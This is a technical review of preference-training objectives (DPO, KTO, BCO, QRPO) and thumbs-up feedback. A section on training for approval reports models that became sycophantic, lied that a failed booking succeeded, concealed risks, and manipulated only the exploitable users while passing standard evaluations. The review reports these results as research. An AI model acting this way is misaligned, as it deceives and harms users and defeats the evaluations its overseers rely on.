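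Most of the disagreements between the two methods involved a tie. On about 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The two methods picked opposite winners on 14.2% of pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both picked a winner.

Some of the mismatch between ratings and rankings is ordinary disagreement between people. When all workers ranked responses, one worker agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie called by only one side as half an agreement. Under the same rule, ratings agreed with rankings 63.1% of the time, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. But the second figure compares two groups of three workers, and it should have been higher if the format made no difference.

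The GPT-3.5-Turbo results are better evidence that format matters, because the same model did both tasks. Its ratings and rankings disagreed on 58% of 42,000 comparisons. When both gave a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found much closer agreement between scores and preferences. Their annotators saw both responses, scored each one and then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. Removing outlying judgements beforehand raised this figure, but the agreement was probably closer mainly because the same people scored and compared the responses in one sitting. A user who clicks a thumbs-up sees one response at a time, as Bansal and colleagues' raters did.

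Even under these favourable conditions, ratings missed some differences. In 45.5% of the pairs where both responses had the same score on the five-point scale, annotators still consistently preferred one response. A thumbs rating has only two levels, so it should produce more ties.

The feedback format also affects evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with a reference model's responses, the rankings model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings model by 5.3. When people scored each response separately, the rankings model gained 4.3 points and the ratings model 5.0. Most published win rates come from direct comparisons, so they may understate what training on ratings achieves.

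### Theory: when only the ratings are biased

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, compare ratings with pairwise comparisons mathematically. They assume a fixed log and a finite number of prompts and responses. They model a rating as a noisy, distorted version of the true reward, where the distortion keeps responses in the right order on average but can stretch or shrink the gaps between them. In their main example, the average rating is the square of the true reward. They assume that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model without distortion.

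Under these assumptions, comparisons have the advantage. With n comparisons, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With squared ratings, it shrinks no faster than 1/n^(1/4) on some problems, even if the log covers every response. At these rates, halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons or 16 times as many ratings.

This advantage depends on the assumption that only ratings are distorted. Ji, Wang and colleagues also apply the same distortion to ratings and comparisons, for a single prompt with two responses and simple additive noise in the ratings. Identifying the better response then takes fewer than σ²/4 times as many ratings as comparisons, where σ measures the noise in the ratings. Fewer ratings than comparisons are therefore needed unless σ exceeds 2, which would be very large noise for rewards between 0 and 1.

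But this second result relies on an assumption that is unfair to comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rewards in that range mean that people choose the best possible response over the worst only 73% of the time. Real annotators would surely do better on such an easy choice.

Ji, Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons probably succeed in practice because people make them with less bias. This is plausible, but they infer it from that success rather than measuring bias. Their model also assumes the same distortion for every rater. It could represent differences in strictness only as random noise, so it doesn't cover the case where leniency depends on which response a person sees.

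### What training for approval has done

Han and colleagues tested their heart-prediction reward on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version of the model. A small weight on this reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%, while a larger weight raised hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%. The model trained with the larger weight also began ending conversations for no reason. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye on every turn.

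In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users tend to give hearts as a conversation closes. These hearts seem to partly reflect the prompt, in which a happy user was about to leave, rather than the quality of the response. Comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt would probably have reduced this problem, because a user in the middle of a task would be unlikely to choose a goodbye over a useful answer.

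Pairs offer much less protection against flattery. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI reports that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and attributes this only partly to the thumbs data. The update combined several changes, including to memory and to the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

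Before release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users. These tests track side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs ratings, and the results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well. Apparently OpenAI saw nothing alarming in the side-by-side comparisons, but this evidence is only suggestive because the company doesn't give separate results for each measure.

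Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern at Anthropic. Users gave thumbs-ups at above-average rates to conversations with its chatbot Claude that could distort their beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. A preference model, a reward model usually trained on comparisons, also sometimes favoured such responses, although it was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

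The most extreme results come from simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on feedback from simulated users, whom other language models played. In each round the latest model talked to these users, and the best- and worst-rated conversations became the next training data. The experiment used 128,000 starting prompts in four settings:

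- **Therapy:** users wanted support for harmful habits, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice:** users were unsure about doing something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics:** the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

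Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had been safety-trained. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions, and it encouraged them while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

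The attempted remedies worked only partly. In the therapy task, the model still became harmful even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to talking users out of booking.

Because the users were simulated, the results are limited evidence of how often this would happen with real people, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic. The mechanism is still credible, and it isn't specific to KTO. They saw similar results in preliminary runs that instead fine-tuned the model on its best-rated conversations.

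Side-by-side comparisons have the same problem, because a user who can't see that a booking failed would still choose "your flight is booked" over an error message. A value baseline wouldn't help, because the lie still scores above the average for its prompt. Who gives the feedback matters more. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its response, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person. It can still fool annotators, but only with tricks that work on annotators in general.

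## Unpaired training against DPO: when it helps and when it hurts

Papers compare unpaired training with DPO in three different settings. Some split existing pairs into single labels, so mainly the objective changes. Some use ratings that never belonged to a pair, which DPO can't train on unless someone supplies a second response. Others replace preferences with numerical scores, which hold more information than a preference or a thumbs-up. If unpaired training beats DPO in one of these settings, that is only weak evidence that it will in the other two.

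### Splitting pairs into single labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-SFT for one pass through UltraFeedback in three ways: with DPO, with KTO on both responses to each prompt, and with KTO on only one of the two.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | KTO, both responses | KTO, one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
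| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

KTO's largest lead over DPO is 13.5 points, on GSM8K. It trails DPO on TydiQA, but that gap disappears when KTO is trained on half the data, so it may be noise.

Every method used a batch of 32 examples. A DPO example is a pair, so KTO took twice as many training steps over the same data. *Humanline* (2025) doubles KTO's batch size to avoid this mismatch. But the extra steps can't explain all of KTO's lead over DPO, because KTO trained on one response per prompt took as many steps as DPO, used half as many responses and still scored 10 points higher on GSM8K.

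All methods used DPO's default learning rate, which should have favoured DPO because KTO usually needs a rate two to ten times higher. Yet DPO barely improved on the starting model, which suggests that its settings were poor too.

*SimPO* (Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen, 2024), which introduces a pairwise method that needs no reference model, provides some evidence for this. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) reproduces some of *SimPO*'s results. In those results, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Mistral-7B from 6.2% to 12.5%, after the same kind of fine-tuning and with the same preference data as in the table above. KTO's score in the table is also 12.5%. The judge's settings may have differed, but the starting scores are nearly the same, so a better-tuned DPO would probably have removed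 KTO's lead on chat.

KTO's lead in mathematics may be more real. Zhang, Zhou and Cai also report that DPO lowered GSM8K accuracy, from 28.1% to 21.8% on Mistral-7B and from 46.3% to 38.7% on Llama-3-8B, so more effective DPO training on chat data might not have helped with mathematics. Some of the difference could still come from how the models format their answers. An appendix to the KTO paper lists a supervised model with a GSM8K score of only 1.0%, which looks more like a formatting failure than an inability to do school-level arithmetic.

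Human judges also preferred KTO in one experiment. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with human rankings of the responses. Annotators compared each trained model's responses with those in the dataset, making 214 comparisons per method. The KTO model won 72.9% of its comparisons and the DPO model won 62.1%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, a gap that could be due to chance.

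The comparison also depends on model size and earlier training. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO performed about equally well on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. In this setting, the models trained with DPO gave much longer responses and tended to ramble and invent entire conversations.

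Other researchers have mostly found KTO equal to or worse than DPO. Matrenok and colleagues left KTO out of their experiments partly because the SimPO study had found it weaker than DPO and SimPO on similar chat benchmarks. In the mathematics experiments described in the section on DRO, DPO beat KTO in four of six comparisons, by as much as 13 points, and KTO won the other two by one point or less. KTO ran with DPO's settings in these experiments.

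Jung and colleagues trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on split pairs, again with shared settings. On a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, KTO gained only about half as much over the starting model as DPO. But cross-entropy with BCO's shifted threshold beat DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. Since this method used the same split labels as KTO, splitting the pairs can't by itself explain KTO's shortfall.

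DPO and KTO perform about equally well in the newest comparison. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds DPO pairs and KTO labels from the same pool of candidate programs, according to whether each program passes its tests. In one set of runs, their scores differ by at most 1.2 points on each of seven measures, and KTO scores higher on five.

These results don't support a general ranking of the two objectives. The results most favourable to KTO are in the KTO paper, whose DPO baseline looks weak on chat. Several of the results against KTO come from runs at a learning rate that is probably too low for it.

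### Ratings that never came in pairs

To check whether KTO benefits from paired data, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's responses above the dataset's own 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so this looks more like a tie than a win for KTO, though a tie with so much less data is still impressive.

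In another test, they discarded up to 90% of the good examples before training Llama-7B, leaving one good example for every ten bad ones. They raised the weight on good examples to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still matched or beat DPO. However, the same paper finds that preference training adds almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so DPO is a weak baseline on Llama-7B.

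Both tests began with preference data, which lacks the large differences in approval between prompts that a product's log can contain. Jung and colleagues simulated such differences with UltraFeedback. They kept one model's responses at a time and labelled a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. For GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses, thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels were fairly balanced on conversational prompts, but approval was much lower on question answering and on FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks.

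KTO did not improve StableLM on two of the three datasets built this way, while BCO improved both StableLM and Mistral on all three. KTO's settings may again have been poor, but a more controlled experiment suggests that the prompts were a cause. Three quarters of its examples were either good answers to conversational prompts or bad answers to FLAN prompts. The rest came from prompts with both a good and a bad answer. KTO made the model worse than its starting point on FLAN tasks, as expected if training penalizes responses for the difficulty of their prompts.

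BCO without an additional correction failed in the same way. The correction multiplies the loss on each thumbs-down by

p(thumbs-up | x) / p(thumbs-down | x),

which a small classifier estimates from the prompt alone. In the running example, the weight is 19 on the easy prompt and 1/19 on the hard one. Thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs then have equal total weight on each prompt, instead of only across the whole log. With the correction, BCO stayed above the starting model on FLAN.

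Like a value network, the classifier predicts approval from the prompt, but it is harder to overfit. Jung and colleagues used logistic regression on embeddings from a frozen model, so their classifier has far less capacity to memorise individual ratings than a language model does. When they trained StableLM on ratings of GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses, plain cross-entropy training won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The shifted threshold raised this to 13.8%, prompt weighting to 14.8%, and the two together to 16.2%.

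DPO can't be applied directly in these last experiments because each prompt has at most one response from the chosen model. A developer could still use a reward model to make pairs from such a log. None of the experiments above compares DPO on those pairs with KTO or BCO trained directly on the ratings, although a developer with a log of thumbs-ups has to choose between them.

### Scores in place of preferences

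Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO, which turns scores into ranks, with three pairwise methods: DPO, REBEL and SimPO. They trained 225 models with each method over the same range of settings and used a validation set to pick the best. The same reward model, ArmoRM, scored the responses for QRPO and REBEL and ranked the pairs for DPO and SimPO. This makes the comparison fairer than most comparisons of KTO with DPO.

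The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length, with uncorrected rates in brackets.

| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 (53.7) | 49.2 (49.6) | 46.3 (45.5) | 50.6 (56.5) |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 (34.3) | 47.0 (39.2) | 39.5 (37.8) | 49.8 (65.6) |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 (49.8) | 44.0 (49.9) | 40.7 (46.5) | 44.4 (46.6) |
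| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 (39.0) | 38.8 (34.8) | 31.5 (35.5) | 38.8 (36.7) |

After the length correction, QRPO beats DPO in three rows and ties in the fourth. The only large gap is 10.4 points, for Llama on UltraFeedback. SimPO, which trains on pairs, is within three points of QRPO in every row. Without the correction, DPO beats QRPO in both Mistral rows, by about three and two points.

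QRPO also did best on LeetCode programming problems, scored by the share of tests a program passes. It reached 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL, 22.3% for SimPO and 20.9% for the starting model. The margins of error are 1.0 point for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO, so the gap between them is suggestive but not conclusive. Fine-tuning on correct programs alone lowered the pass rate to 18.8%.

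A score contains strictly more information than a preference, as Matrenok and colleagues argue, but their results don't show that the extra information produced the gains. REBEL also used the scores, and it did worse than DPO on LeetCode and in three of the four rows of the table. In the Magpie-Air runs, QRPO used a single reference response, which reduces each score to a comparison with one other response. QRPO's lead in those rows must therefore come from its fixed targets, its training responses or chance, rather than from finer scores.

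Length bias seems to depend more on whether a method uses scores than on whether it trains on pairs. Matrenok and colleagues found that, for the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer responses had higher log-ratios under DPO and SimPO, but much less so under QRPO and REBEL. ArmoRM's scores include a correction for length, which they suspect is lost when the scores are turned into bare preferences. REBEL trains on pairs, so a method can reduce the bias without giving them up. However, a weak correlation between length and log-ratio doesn't guarantee short answers. QRPO's uncorrected win rate for Llama on UltraFeedback is 16 points above its length-corrected one, which suggests that this model wrote much longer responses than the ones it competed against.

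Developers can also add graded information to DPO itself. Zhang, Zhou and Cai first train a separate preference model on the pairs, then train the policy on a mixture of the original labels and that model's probabilities. In a controlled test with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised the average win rate from DPO's 63.3% to 68.0% and increased training time from 0.92 to 1.55 hours.

DRO also learns from scores, but its original paper does not compare it with DPO, and Matrenok and colleagues note that it has no open implementation. The most direct evidence remains the mathematics experiments in which neither method was consistently better.

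### When both responses are good

One argument for unpaired training is that pairs can hurt by forcing the model to demote one of two good responses. Suppose two responses to a prompt outscore 95% and 85% of the reference policy's answers. At τ = 0.1, QRPO gives them target log-ratios of +1.8 and +0.8, so both become more likely. DPO pushes the probability of the better one up and the other down.

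With a single label per pair, every DPO update pushes the rejected response's probability down. The objective doesn't strictly require this, because both log-ratios could rise as long as the gap between them is right.

This explanation can't account for KTO's wins on split pairs, because KTO labels the second response a thumbs-down and pushes it down too. It could account for QRPO's wins, but the evidence is mixed. Magpie-Air's responses come from a stronger model than those being trained, so its pairs should often contain two good responses. For Mistral, QRPO's lead over DPO was larger on Magpie-Air than on UltraFeedback, but for Llama it was much smaller.

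### When both probabilities fall

A second objection is that DPO can make the preferred response less likely along with the rejected one, because its loss depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. A pair with log-ratios of +1 and −1 has the same loss as a pair with −5 and −7, although in the second pair the preferred response has become about 150 times less likely. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the data, which nobody has rated.

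Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, analyse why DPO's built-in penalty doesn't prevent this. Let ρ be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Near the reference policy, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − (τ/2)ρ + (τ²/8)ρ².

The middle term widens the gap, and the squared term resists. As with DRO, the squared term would act like the KL penalty if the responses came from the current policy. For responses from the reference policy, its gradient is instead proportional to

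E[(log-ratio(y) − average log-ratio) ∇log π(y|x)].

In this expression, the weights on the responses average to zero, so the penalty doesn't itself push all their probabilities down. Nguyen and colleagues split the expression in two and point to a part that lowers the probability of every logged response, more strongly as the policy drifts, but the other part offsets it. The penalty's weakness is that it does nothing to stop all the log-ratios from falling together. A plausible reason they fall is that the two responses in a pair often share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other.

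The problem can considerably reduce performance in practice. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts with weak regularisation (τ = 0.01), DPO and most of its variants performed best after 30–40% of the data and then deteriorated. Weighting each pair by how likely its responses are under the current policy largely prevented the decline. The same change raised the win rate from 71.1% to 74.0% on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Because this method still trains on pairs, the problem isn't a decisive reason to abandon them.

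Unpaired training doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO also lowers the probability of both good and bad examples if the learning rate is too high, which matters because KTO needs a higher rate than DPO. QRPO's fixed targets control each response separately, but at a low temperature the targets are positive only for responses that outrank nearly all of the reference policy's answers. Good responses that fall short of that threshold still become less likely.

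### When preferences contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues' third explanation is that DPO handles disagreement badly. Their Theorem 4.3 considers a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. A share p of the labels prefers A, with p above one half, and the rest prefer B. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives τ times the difference in log-ratios as log(p/(1 − p)), so the optimal policy satisfies

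π(A)/π(B) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ) × πref(A)/πref(B).

With a 60:40 split favoring A, p/(1 − p) is 1.5. At τ = 0.1, DPO multiplies the probability of A relative to B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. B therefore remains more likely than A only if the reference policy made it more than about 58 times as likely. At τ = 1, a ratio above 1.5 is enough.

| Share of labels preferring A | Reference ratio above which B stays ahead, τ = 1 | The same, τ = 0.1 |
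|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 58 |
| 75% | 3 | 59,000 |

A ratio of 58 is common between whole responses. If each token has an average log-probability of −1, a response that is five tokens longer is 148 times less likely. The condition in the theorem will therefore often hold.

It is less clear that this counts against DPO, because the theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's update. KTO makes A more likely relative to B, but so does DPO when it starts from the reference policy. DPO then stops at a finite ratio of A's probability to B's because its objective penalizes moving away from that policy. KTO doesn't stop, and with enough training it would choose A almost every time.

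Which behaviour is better depends on why the labels conflict. A strong preference for A is right if the 40% of labels that favour B are mistakes, but if 40% of people really like B better, training with KTO discards their preference. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO favours the majority's preference and that this would be unfair under many theories of fairness.

The theorem is also a poor fit for UltraFeedback, where KTO had its largest lead. GPT-4 scored each response there once, so the data doesn't contain opposite verdicts on the same pair, and contradictions could arise only between similar pairs.

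Wrong labels hurt DPO. When Zhang, Zhou and Cai flipped 30% of the preferences in their controlled test, DPO's average win rate fell from 63.3% to 49.1%, and with 45% flipped it fell to 37.6%. These averages include comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses. Against the starting model alone, DPO still won 66.0% of the time with 30% flipped. The test didn't include KTO, so it can't show whether KTO would have lost less.

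### What pairs provide

The strongest argument for pairs is that they remove the effect of the prompt exactly, with nothing to estimate. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a result that helps make this precise. Suppose that, for each prompt, preferred responses come from a distribution p⁺(y|x) and rejected ones come independently from p⁻(y|x). The comparisons then fit the Bradley–Terry model that DPO assumes, and the score of a response is

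log(p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x)).

Now remove the pairing and train a classifier to separate the good responses from the bad ones. With equal numbers of each, its ideal score is

log(p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x)) + log(p⁺(x) / p⁻(x)).

The extra term, which does not arise with paired data, measures how much more often the prompt appears with a thumbs-up than with a thumbs-down. In the running example it is +2.94 on the easy prompt and −2.94 on the hard one. BCO without prompt weighting trains the policy to fit this term, although it has nothing to do with which response is better. Jung and colleagues' weight cancels it, but only as well as their classifier estimates approval for each prompt.

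Pukdee and colleagues also show how training on pairs can be limited. If preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, for example because they are circular, training finds the closest fit on the pairs that people happened to compare. How much data it needs depends on how decisive the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the responses. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare either of the first two with either of the last two, we can't tell from the data whether A is better than C. Ratings on a common scale avoid this gap if raters use the scale consistently.

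### Choosing an objective

The evidence favours different objectives depending on what data a developer has.

| Situation | Favoured choice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, consistent pairs and a model that has had supervised fine-tuning | DPO or another pairwise method | The SimPO study and most of the mathematics comparisons; DPO's losses when Zhang, Zhou and Cai flipped labels |
| Pairs from many people who often disagree | KTO is worth testing, with its own learning rate | Human judges on OpenAssistant; Theorem 4.3 gives only weak support |
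| Pairs, but no supervised fine-tuning | KTO | Ethayarajh and colleagues' Llama models, on which DPO's responses became much longer |
| Thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, with similar approval rates across prompts | KTO or BCO | KTO roughly matched DPO with one response per prompt |
| Thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, with very different approval rates | BCO with prompt weighting | Jung and colleagues' simulations, in which KTO sometimes did worse than the starting model |
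| Reliable scores and a way to score new responses | QRPO, for a gain that is usually small | Matrenok and colleagues' comparison with equal tuning |

A developer who already has pairs can split them to try both kinds of objective without collecting new labels. Each method needs its own learning rate search, because a shared rate has distorted many of the comparisons above. Someone who has only ratings should first check how much approval varies between types of prompt, since that determines whether a shared threshold is safe.
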